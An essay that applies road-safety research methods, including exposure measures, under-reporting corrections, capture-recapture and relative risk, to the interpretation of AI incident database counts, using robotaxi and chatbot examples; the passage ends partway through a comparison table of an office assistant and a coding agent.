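# Reading AI incident records with the methods of road-safety research

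## What a count of incidents can and cannot show

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm, or allegedly caused harm. Policymakers, journalists and researchers use these databases to learn what goes wrong with AI in use. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

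### Two databases and their definitions

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020 and depends on contributors. They mostly send in news articles, with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts, and human editors decide whether each submission describes a new incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people.

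The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". Allegations and near misses therefore count, but the report must concern a specific event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the headline "AI and deepfakes present new risks for internet relationships" as one that does not qualify, because it lacks a specific example. Editors file such reports separately, as "issues". In mid-November 2026 the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1828, which is an identifier and not an exact total.

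The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

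On 5 December 2026, the live page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed a combined total of about 19,660 incidents and hazards. Earlier in the year, Mengesha and colleagues had found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Many hazards are only statements about danger. The entries for 5 December include a speech on AI risks by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and a warning about human extinction from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Neither would be an incident under the other database's rules.

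Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They screened the OECD's records for actual harm and merged entries about the same event, which left 9,001 distinct incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor. A looser definition of an incident gives a much larger number. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed a report by the news site Axios on incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of those incidents had caused no known harm in the real world.

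### How the totals reach the public

The public mostly hears that incident counts are rising. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The trade publication AI News printed those totals alongside a peak of 435 incidents a month in the OECD monitor. In August 2026, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) drew on a different collection, the Loss of Control Observatory, which had more than 300 reports in July, almost double the number in June.

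Writers interpret the same rise in recorded AI incidents differently. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links it to the spread of AI systems. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which starts the series at 149 incidents in 2023, treats it as a sign of "a widening gap between deployment pace and assurance capacity". Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience.

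People tend to drop caveats like his when they repeat a figure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four days after the database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", the Guardian ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study".

### Three factors in one number

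Michael Santoro, a professor of management, calls the underlying difficulty the denominator problem. If reported harms double in a year, writes Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, then systems may be failing more often, or reporting may have improved, or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. The count alone fits all four. A short equation keeps these possibilities apart:

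**N = E × r × q**

N is the recorded count: the number of incidents of a given kind that a database holds for a given period.

E is exposure, the amount of opportunity for an incident to occur. It might be measured in miles driven for cars, conversations for a chatbot, or tasks done for a coding agent, and the result depends on the unit chosen.

The true incident rate, r, is the number of incidents that happened divided by exposure. Most people mean this rate when they ask whether a system is getting safer.

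The last term, q, is the recording probability, the chance that an incident is recorded. It depends on every step between the event and a database entry, from whether anyone noticed the harm to whether an editor had time to process the report. Duplicate entries distort q, since an event that appears three times adds three to N.

The equation holds by definition when r and q stand for what actually happened in the period. Its practical use is in comparing two periods:

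r₂ / r₁ = (N₂ / N₁) ÷ [(E₂ / E₁) × (q₂ / q₁)]

Suppose an AI system performs one million tasks in its first year and causes one incident per thousand tasks, or 1,000 incidents. If one in ten enters the record, the database contains 100. In the second year it contains 200, and headlines report that incidents have doubled. But the system now performs three million tasks, and 15% of incidents enter the record. The true rate per task has changed by a factor of 2 / (3 × 1.5), or about 0.44, so each task is less than half as risky as before. Total harm has still grown, because the system caused about 1,333 incidents in the second year.

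If exposure instead grew by only a fifth and recording did not change, the same doubling in recorded incidents would mean that the true rate rose by two thirds.

The published totals rose from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55, so the true rate went up only if the product of exposure and recording probability grew by less than 55%. Nobody has measured either for AI as a whole, and a single exposure figure probably could not exist for a total that mixes robotaxis, deepfake scams and chatbots. The total also combines categories with different trends. According to Booth, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022.

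The chance that an incident is recorded can change for ordinary reasons. The AI Incident Database added 108 incident numbers in the three months to January 2026, by the count in Atherton's February roundup, and 148 in the three months to July. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around an election there led him to search the local press and work backwards in time. His search produced the cluster, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. Our World in Data (2025) notes beside its chart, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, that late additions also change the totals for earlier years.

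The OECD partly corrects for media attention by dividing the number of incidents by the volume of AI news. It states on its monitor's page that incidents have gone down as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the monitor, describes the share as stable. This figure does not measure how much AI is used, so a year of heavy coverage of AI stock prices would lower it without making any system safer.

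### Two attempts to supply the denominator

Mengesha and colleagues examined a case in which the count and the rate appear to move in opposite directions. They asked in how many conversations about suicide or self-harm with US users a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and from eight to 77 in the OECD monitor. Removing duplicates and general trend stories reduced the OECD figures to one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

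The researchers then estimated the quantities directly, from user numbers and from figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT. Relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a bad response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to 33%, about 0.56 of its earlier value.

The estimated fall comes entirely from one input, the share of bad responses, which the researchers took from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations and applied to every other company's chatbot. When they allowed for uncertainty in their figures, their analysis gave 58.6% of the weight to a falling rate with growing exposure, 9.8% to a rising rate, and the rest to no clear classification. The case shows that a sixfold rise in entries is compatible with a falling rate, but it is much weaker evidence that the rate fell.

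Self-driving cars allow a better check, because companies that test them in California must report both their collisions and their autonomous miles. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. It was weak partly because the database had only zero to four such incidents a month, and counts that small vary a lot by chance. Still, someone following only the database would have learned almost nothing about when collisions rose or fell. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the incident count stayed flat while incidents per million miles trended downwards, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274) and may be noise.

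These papers and Santoro's essay are not independent sources. All three came out of work involving the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact, and Santoro advised on that work.

### What a bare count is good for

A single well-documented entry proves that a kind of harm occurs, which settles any argument about whether it is merely hypothetical.

A count also sets a lower bound. If a database holds 50 verified cases of a harm, at least 50 happened, whatever E and q are. Mengesha and colleagues use database counts as a lower bound on their estimates. For the bound to be reliable, someone first has to remove duplicates, hazards and allegations that turned out to be false. The bound applies to events, and one event can have many victims. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

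Incident entries can also describe what happened in detail. The entry for an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, includes the city's account of how the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and struck a stone wall, with no injuries. An engineer can build a safety test from that account without knowing how many miles such buses drive. McGregor and colleagues proposed collecting "variants", repeated incidents with the same causes and systems, for the same purpose.

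### Why road safety is a useful model

Most AI incidents are more like road crashes than like accidents in aviation or nuclear power, the usual comparisons for AI safety. Aviation and nuclear safety methods centre on rare accidents that specialists investigate at length, whereas AI incidents and road crashes are numerous, mostly small, and seldom investigated thoroughly. Police records miss a large share of minor collisions, and the people involved often disagree about who was to blame. Road-safety researchers have worked with records of this kind for about sixty years and have learned where their methods fail.

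The comparison with road crashes has limits. Few drivers crash on purpose, but scams and influence operations account for 52 of the 148 incident numbers in Atherton's summer batch. Attackers do not report how often they try, so exposure is far harder to define than it is for driving.

Discussions of AI incidents regularly contain two errors that road-safety researchers learned to avoid. The first is to leave out the denominator and read the count N as though it were the rate r. The second is to treat a fault label as an explanation. A fault label assigns an incident to one party or cause, such as "driver error", "user error" or "misuse", and often reflects who was visible. Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, Meta gets implicated, while the tools the scammers used go unreported.

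### Relative risk and odds ratio

Most of the methods for avoiding these errors compare groups, and they rely on two measures. Suppose that two AI assistants, A and B, each perform 10,000 tasks, with these invented results:

| | Tasks with an incident | Tasks without an incident | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | a = 30 | b = 9,970 | 10,000 |
| Assistant B | c = 10 | d = 9,990 | 10,000 |

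The relative risk is one group's incident rate divided by the other's. Here it is (30 / 10,000) ÷ (10 / 10,000) = 3.

The odds ratio compares the two columns. Among tasks with an incident, the odds that the assistant was A are a / c, or 3. Among tasks without one, the odds are b / d, or about 0.998. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio, ad / bc, which is about 3.006.

The two results nearly agree because incidents are rare. If A had failed in 6,000 tasks and B in 2,000, the relative risk would still be 3, but the odds ratio would be 6. Reading that odds ratio as "six times as risky" would overstate the relative risk by a factor of two.

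The odds ratio has the advantage of not requiring the totals. If the operator kept every incident but only a random one in a hundred of the uneventful tasks, about 100 uneventful tasks would remain for each assistant. Rates calculated from those rows would give a false relative risk of about 2.5. The odds ratio would stay at about 3, because the sampling fraction appears in both b and d and cancels. If the comparison column is instead a fair sample of all tasks, including those with incidents, the odds ratio equals the relative risk exactly, however common incidents are.

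Recording probability can cancel in the same way, but only if it is equal for both groups. When an analyst counts only recorded incidents, the apparent relative risk is the true relative risk multiplied by the ratio of recording probabilities, (r_A / r_B) × (q_A / q_B). If journalists follow assistant A so closely that its incidents are three times as likely to be recorded as assistant B's, two equally safe assistants would have an apparent relative risk of 3.

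## How an event becomes a record

The recording probability q is the product of several probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between a harmful event and an entry in a public database: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with the database's definition. Their example of harm that rarely gets through is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes.

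### The six filters

Someone first has to detect the harm. A rejected loan applicant sees one refusal, and the pattern becomes visible only when somebody compares many applicants. That person then has to attribute the pattern to an AI system and not to the lender's staff or policy. Somebody also has to record it, and the record has to survive, which is less likely once the lender has replaced the model.

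A record in a company's files is not included in a public count until it reaches someone who reports it. Companies differ in how much they disclose, and reporting laws do not always make incidents public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that California's law on frontier AI, and New York's from 2027, require a few developers to report the most serious incidents but not to disclose them publicly. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to authorities that have no duty to publish them.

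The report then has to enter a database. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit incidents they happen to read about. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a later article about the same event may become a second entry.

The last filter is the definition of an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The harm has no clear start or end date, and editors could count it as one incident or as one per family.

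Modest losses at each filter add up to a large one. Suppose each of the six filters passes 80% of the robotaxi collisions that reach it. Then 0.8⁶, or 26%, of collisions reach the database. If each filter passes 60% of unfair credit decisions, only 4.7% reach it. From 1,000 events of each kind, the database would hold about 262 collisions and 47 credit decisions, and a reader would think collisions were more than five times as common. Fixing one filter does not help much, since perfect detection would raise the number of credit decisions from 47 to only 78.

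Analysts can miss further incidents when they search a database. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined 721 incidents in the AI Incident Database for harm to workers. The database had no filter for such harm, so Ledford used keyword searches, which returned 126 incidents. After checking these by hand, he judged 57 relevant.

### What police records miss

Road-safety researchers can measure these losses because hospitals keep their own records. *Incomplete Accident Reporting* (Elvik and Mysen, 1999) pooled 49 studies from 13 countries. Official statistics included about 95% of deaths, 70% of injuries requiring hospital admission, 25% of those treated in outpatient clinics and 10% of those treated outside hospitals. Coverage of hospital-treated injuries ranged from 21% to 88% across countries.

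The type of road user matters as much as the severity. Janstrup, Kaplan and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding traffic crash under-reporting*, linked police and hospital records from the Danish province of Funen. They estimated the share of injured people whom the police had recorded in 2003:

| Road user | Severe injury | Slight or suspected injury |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupant | 73% | 31% |
| Pedestrian | 60% | 22% |
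| Moped rider | 52% | 23% |
| Motorcyclist | 35% | 10% |
| Cyclist | 15% | 6% |

A severely injured car occupant was about 12 times as likely to appear in police records as a slightly injured cyclist. Someone who set priorities from those records alone would badly underestimate the danger to cyclists.

Selective recording also makes crashes look deadlier than they are. *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries*, a study of one road in Pakistan, found that police recorded one in five deaths but only one in ten injuries. Deaths per hundred injuries were twice as high in police records as in ambulance and hospital records. AI incident databases that rely on news probably have a similar bias towards dramatic harm.

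### How researchers correct for the missing crashes

One way to estimate how many crashes go unreported is to ask the public. In a telephone survey for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, people described 2,299 crashes. After weighting, about 30% had not been reported to the police. Companies that compare their self-driving cars with human drivers use estimates of this kind to adjust for unreported crashes.

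The other main method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate animal populations. It needs two lists of the same kind of event. If hospitals have a third of the people on the police list, they probably have about a third of everyone. Janstrup and colleagues used this version of the formula:

**T = (p + 1)(h + 1) / (B + 1) − 1**

T, the estimated true total, corresponds to E × r. The police list has p people, the hospital list has h, and B people appear on both. In Funen in 2003, p was 2,739, h was 3,854 and B was 927, so T was about 11,381. The police had recorded about 24% of that total.

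The formula assumes that nobody joins or leaves the population, that researchers match the lists correctly, that the lists are independent, and that everyone is equally likely to appear on a given list. Janstrup and colleagues accept the first two assumptions for their data and doubt the last two. When police call an ambulance, the same person tends to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

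The estimate is too high when people on one list are less likely than average to be on the other. The Funen police list included people from crashes with only material damage, few of whom had reason to visit a hospital. When the researchers estimated deaths, severe injuries and slight injuries separately, the three figures for 2003 added up to about 4,800, less than half the pooled total.

Matching errors matter just as much. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* compared 3,587 health records with 1,432 police records in Bamako, Mali. Software matched 400 people, a manual check found another 203, and the estimated total was 8,512 people. With only the software's matches, the same formula would have given about 12,800.

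The two main AI databases would be a poor pair for this method. Both draw mostly on news, so an event in one is more likely to be in the other, and the estimated total would be too low. AI incidents also have no equivalent of the Danish civil registration number, which allowed exact matching in Funen.

### A test against mandatory reports

A media-based record can miss many self-driving car collisions. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with California's collision reports, which companies must file with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. The DMV recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database recorded at most four incidents. The researchers say the two series overlap for 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

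The correlation of 0.123 between the two monthly series means one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Because news coverage can lag behind events, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at two months, and no shift gave a statistically significant result, so delay is not the main explanation for the weak correlation.

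The database's small counts could lower the correlation a good deal on their own. If collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and the press picked up 7% of them at random, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4, even though the recording probability never changed. The two sources also differ in scope. The database's self-driving incidents include events outside California, as well as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which would never appear in a DMV collision report.

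The researchers next assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", once from each series. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Some matches would happen by luck, so they calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement here was 9.7%, so kappa was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

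However, the phase rules made a high kappa impossible. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, and the rules put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series had no months in that phase, so only the other 39 months could match, and kappa could not have exceeded about 0.40. The low score therefore reflects the classification scheme as well as the quality of the record.

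Changepoint analysis, which finds the dates when the average level of a series shifts, avoids that problem. The DMV series had five changepoints, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The database series had three, in February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024, so only the February 2021 and November 2024 changepoints coincided. Abraham and colleagues think the DMV changepoints missing from the database series probably reflect changes to testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company that halted operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

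The flat incident count and the falling rate per mile are based on only 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years, a large drop if real. But a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the rate were constant.

Abraham and colleagues take these trends to suggest that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, drives the number of incidents. The data are too weak to establish that. Incidents divided by miles equals r × q, so the figure would also fall if journalists lost interest in minor collisions. The figure isn't a true rate either, because the miles come only from California while the incidents come from several jurisdictions.

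### Can informed readers do better?

Abraham and colleagues accept that statistics alone cannot recover the pattern in the DMV data, but argue in their conference abstract that reading by people who know the industry "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". They read the database's reports without the DMV figures and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded collision in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and the Cruise pedestrian case in October 2023.

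The dates support this only weakly. February 2016 is before the comparison begins, so nobody can check it. June 2022 is six months after the nearest DMV changepoint, and October 2023 is two months after one. The five DMV changepoints are so spread out that about three quarters of the months between January 2019 and February 2025 lie within six months of one, so a month chosen at random would usually be at least as close to a changepoint as June 2022 is. The readers named no turning point near the other three changepoints, which are in April 2020, February 2021 and November 2024.

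They were also running the study and already knew the industry's history. In a fairer test, outside experts would name dates for a field whose mandatory data they had not seen, and the researchers would set the margin for a match in advance.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so they attribute changes in the number of incidents mostly to miles driven. A reader who assumes that r is steady or falling can find changes in E but could not notice a car becoming less safe. The researchers acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. The reports are useful for that narrower purpose because they show which company was operating where and why it stopped.

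### When a constant bias cancels

Comparing two periods can avoid some of these problems. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel in a trend, "assuming a fixed measurement protocol". They cancel because q affects the comparison only through the ratio q₂ / q₁, which is 1 if q is the same in both periods. The expected trend is then the same whether the database catches 50% of incidents or 5%, but the estimate is less precise at 5%. Hauer and Hakkert, in *Extent and some implications of incomplete accident reporting*, found that the variance of a safety estimate is inversely proportional to the square of the share of accidents reported. By that rule, a fall in reporting from 50% to 10% makes the margin of error five times as wide.

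False entries distort the percentage change in a database's annual count unless they make up a constant proportion of new entries. If a database gains 50 false entries every year while its new genuine entries rise from 50 to 100 a year, the annual total rises from 100 to 150, and a doubling looks like a 50% increase.

The mix of incidents also has to stay the same. Suppose that half of all dramatic incidents enter a database but only 5% of diffuse ones do. In one year there are 100 dramatic and 1,000 diffuse incidents, and the database gains 100 entries. The next year there are 200 and 900, and it gains 145. Recorded incidents have risen by 45% although the true total is still 1,100 and neither recording probability has changed.

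A scandal can change q abruptly. After October 2023, Cruise's collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but recorded incidents did not fall even though a large fleet had stopped driving.

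A new law has a similar effect if it makes hidden incidents public. If California or New York began to publish the reports that their AI laws require, public counts could rise sharply even if the systems had not changed. A law that requires reports only to a regulator would barely change those counts.

New recording tools can also make figures from different years hard to compare. British police officers used to judge for themselves whether an injury was serious. Since 2012, most forces have switched to systems in which officers choose injuries from a list and software assigns the severity. According to the Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain*, an early analysis suggested that the two main systems had added between 5% and 15% to the national total of serious injuries. The increase was marked in London but small in Durham, where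 officers already worked in a similar way, so one national correction would not have suited both forces. The department tells analysts to adjust the figures whenever a comparison spans the switch or mixes the two methods. A new language model in the OECD monitor's sorting step could cause the same problem.

Slow changes in reporting are harder to notice. A 1981 NHTSA survey found that 47% of US crashes went unreported, compared with about 30% in the later survey. If the two surveys are comparable, the reported share grew from 53% to about 70%, enough to raise police counts by about 32% even if the number of crashes stayed the same. Abraham and colleagues found a change in the AI Incident Database too. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took several years to enter it, while the median delay after 2021 was one day.

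An analyst who cannot show that q stayed constant can still work out how much it would have to change to explain a trend. For example, a recording effect of 5% to 15% could explain all of a 10% rise in serious injuries in Britain across the switch to the new systems, but only part of a 50% rise.

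## Choosing the measure of exposure

Even if every incident were recorded, an analyst would still have to choose a unit of exposure to divide the count by. Road-safety researchers have used distance, time, trips, registered vehicles, licensed drivers and encounters between vehicles. The choice matters because two units can rank the same groups in opposite orders.

### Rankings that depend on the unit

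Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw (2012), in *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode*, compared death rates for driving, cycling and walking in England between 2007 and 2009. They took distances from a national travel survey and converted them into hours, using average speeds of 39 km/h for driving, 12.2 for cycling and 4.2 for walking. For men, the results were:

| | Deaths per billion km | Deaths per million hours |
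|---|---|---|
| Driving | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| Cycling | 37 | 0.45 |
| Walking | 61 | 0.26 |

Walking is the most dangerous per kilometre, and cycling is the most dangerous per hour. Driving is the safest on both measures, but walking is 16 times as dangerous as driving per kilometre and only 1.7 times as dangerous per hour.

Mindell and colleagues prefer to measure exposure in hours, because surveys in many countries find that people travel for about an hour a day however they travel. Hours suit a comparison of travel habits, but someone who has to get to an office three kilometres away needs the rate per kilometre, since walking there takes almost three times as long as cycling. Hours are also harder to measure. *Pedestrian injuries in collisions with pedal cycles* notes that figures for travel time rely largely on self-reports, and gives rates based on both traffic counts and survey hours.

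Governments keep lists of licensed drivers and registered vehicles, so these are easy to count. But a car that stays in a garage counts as much as a taxi. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, uses data on drivers aged 26 to 40 to show how far a rate per driver can diverge from a rate per kilometre:

| Average distance driven in a year | Crashes per million km | Expected crashes per driver per year |
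|---|---|---|
| 1,272 km | 72.4 | 0.092 |
| 8,497 km | 14.7 | 0.125 |
| 25,536 km | 5.8 | 0.148 |

The people who drove least had 12 times as many crashes per kilometre as those who drove most, but the fewest crashes per driver. An insurer setting an annual premium would want the rate per driver, and a planner estimating the effect of extra traffic might start with the rate per kilometre.

A report from SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, concludes that researchers should define exposure to suit the issue they are studying. Distance is the most common choice, but *An Investigation of the Underlying Assumptions of Quasi-Induced Exposure* (Jiang, 2005) points out that distance data are often missing or too coarse. Few surveys could show how far young men drive on local streets on a Friday night, for example, which is one reason some researchers estimate exposure from the crash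 records themselves.

### Why low-mileage drivers look dangerous

Teenagers and elderly people drive relatively little and have high crash rates per mile. Janke (1991), in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk*, argued that these rates exaggerate the danger. Using crashes per mile to measure risk assumes that someone who drives half as far should have half as many crashes. Janke showed that the data do not fit this assumption, and that it would fail even for equally competent drivers.

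Her main explanation is the type of road. People who drive little do much of their driving on congested city streets with two-way traffic, while people who drive a lot do most of theirs on freeways, where driving is simpler and there are far fewer crashes per mile.

As an invented example, suppose every driver has six crashes per million miles on city streets and two per million on freeways. One driver covers 2,500 city miles and 500 freeway miles a year, and another covers 3,000 and 9,000. The first can expect 0.016 crashes a year and the second 0.036. Their overall rates are 5.3 and 3.0 crashes per million miles, so the first driver looks 78% more dangerous, although both have the same crash rate on each type of road.

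The mistake can affect policy. In *Traffic Accidents and Convictions*, Mercer (1989) found that older drivers had a higher crash rate than younger ones after allowing for distance, and argued that safety measures should not target young men at the expense of older and female drivers. If Janke is right, part of that difference could come from where the groups drive.

Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, tested how the measure of exposure affects comparisons of driver death rates by age in the United States. Compared with men in their sixties, men aged 70 or over had a death rate 73% higher per mile, 44% higher per hour and 30% higher per trip. For women, the differences were 108%, 64% and 54%.

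The researchers also devised a combined measure, minutes per mile multiplied by the number of trips, which is meant to be high for people who drive mostly in towns. It reduced the difference to 9% for men and 22% for women. These two figures are less trustworthy than the others because the formula gives two people who make the same number of trips at the same speed the same exposure, even if one drives twice as far. The remaining difference may also reflect frailty, since an older driver is more likely to die in a given crash.

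*If you double your mileage do you double your accident risk* lists three possible explanations for the pattern besides road type: people who drive a lot may improve through practice, poor drivers may avoid driving, and people who drive a lot may take extra care. If poor drivers do avoid driving, the high crash rate per mile among low-mileage drivers is partly due to worse driving. Rolison and Moutari cite evidence that low-mileage drivers have higher crash rates at every age, so impairment in old age cannot explain the whole pattern.

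Elvik combined four studies and found that the crash rate per kilometre is proportional to distance driven raised to the power −0.681. By that curve, someone who drives twice as far as another person has only about 25% more crashes. The curve comes from comparing different people, so it does not show what would happen if one person doubled their driving.

### When crashes do not rise in proportion to traffic

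The same problem arises with roads and junctions. Qin (2004), citing a 1995 paper by Hauer, explains that a crash rate is useful only if the number of crashes rises linearly with exposure. Qin, Ivan and colleagues conclude in *Hierarchical Bayesian Estimation of Safety Performance Functions for Two-Lane Highways* that simple rates should not be used to compare sites with different amounts of traffic.

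The reason is easiest to see in a formula. Let C be the expected number of crashes, V the traffic volume, and a and b constants for a type of road:

**C = a × Vᵇ, so C / V = a × Vᵇ⁻¹**

If b is 1, the rate C / V is the same at every volume. If b is less than 1, the rate falls as traffic grows, even though nothing about the road has changed.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives a formula of this kind for junctions with traffic lights in a Michigan county. Crashes are proportional to x⁰·³⁵² × y⁰·³⁴³, where x and y are the traffic volumes on the two roads. If both volumes double, crashes rise by 62% and the rate per vehicle falls by 19%. Suppose engineers also rebuild the junction in a way that causes 10% more crashes at any given volume. Crashes then rise by 78%, but the rate per vehicle still falls by 11%, so the rebuilding looks like a success when judged by that rate.

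An analyst can avoid that error by comparing the junction's crashes with the number the curve predicts for its new traffic. But the curve may be uncertain. When FHWA fitted the same type of formula with a different statistical method, the exponents were 0.737 and 0.405. They add up to more than 1, so doubling the traffic would raise the crash rate per vehicle by about 10%.

Elvik describes a later example from Hauer in which the choice of denominator determines which of two junction designs has the lower crash rate. One design gives drivers turning left a protected signal before the period in which they must find gaps in oncoming traffic, and the other gives it afterwards. The later signal has the lower crash rate per left-turning vehicle. If the denominator is the sum of left-turning and oncoming vehicles, the two designs have the same rate. If it is the product of the two flows, the earlier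 signal has the lower rate. Elvik comments that it is not obvious which measure, if any, best reflects the opportunity for a crash.

### Exposure as events that could end in a crash

Elvik proposes counting opportunities for accidents. He defines exposure as any event, limited in time and space, that could become an accident and requires road users' attention. Examples are two vehicles passing in opposite directions, two vehicles arriving at a junction at once, a lane change, braking, overtaking, and steering through a bend. Risk is then the proportion of these events that end in an accident, which is a probability. An accident rate per kilometre is not a probability, because a kilometre of travel is not a trial with two possible outcomes.

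Elvik roughly estimates that someone who drives 13,000 km a year in Norway goes through about 78,000 of these events, including 36,250 encounters with oncoming vehicles and 26,480 bends. The total leaves out interactions with pedestrians and cyclists.

Events such as encounters between vehicles can grow much faster than traffic. Elvik estimates encounters at a point on a road as the square of half the traffic volume, so a rise from 1,000 to 10,000 vehicles a day multiplies encounters by 100. In a model he cites, collisions between vehicles grow with traffic to the power 1.1, so the same rise multiplies collisions by 12.6. The road then has 26% more collisions per vehicle but 87% fewer per encounter.

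Elvik expects the risk per event to fall as events become more common, because people learn from repetition. He cites a study in which rain or snow raised crash rates more after a long dry spell than after a short one. He therefore thinks researchers should stop looking for a measure of exposure that is independent of risk. The studies he reviews all use older measures such as distance, and he does not regard them as a strict test of his theory.

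The definition also has practical limits. Elvik accepts that some crashes, such as running off a straight road, do not belong to any countable event. Bjørnskau and Ingebrigtsen (2015) agree that events are the best measure in theory, but warn that they can hide the factors that cause accidents. For example, someone who follows other cars too closely brakes more often, so dividing that person's crashes by braking events makes bad driving look like extra exposure. Bjørnskau and Ingebrigtsen conclude that distance is often the better choice.

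### Units for AI systems

The candidate units for AI raise the same difficulties:

| Unit | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How likely is a person who uses the system to experience this harm in a given period? | Light and heavy users count equally |
| Conversations | How likely is one session to go wrong? | A session may last one message or several hundred |
| Tasks | How many incidents occur for each piece of work done? | Tasks differ in size, and someone has to define them |
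| Tool actions, such as running a command or sending an email | How often does a single step cause harm? | Harmless steps dilute the rate |
| Hours of autonomous work | How many incidents should an operator expect while the system runs unsupervised? | A faster system does more in an hour |
| Situations in which the harm is possible | When the harm could happen, how often does it? | Someone has to recognise the situations |

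In healthcare, Santoro lists three possible denominators: each output of a model, each clinical decision made with AI advice, and each patient encounter in which an AI system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs. If 1,000 encounters involve 200 outputs each and five patients come to harm, the rate is 0.5% per encounter and 0.0025% per output. A supplier and a patients' group could therefore quote accurate rates that differ by a factor of 200.

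A ranking can also flip when the measure of exposure changes. Suppose an office assistant and a coding agent each cause ten incidents in a month, but the office assistant takes one action per conversation and the coding agent takes 50.

| | Office assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Conversations | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Actions | 10,000 | 100,000 |
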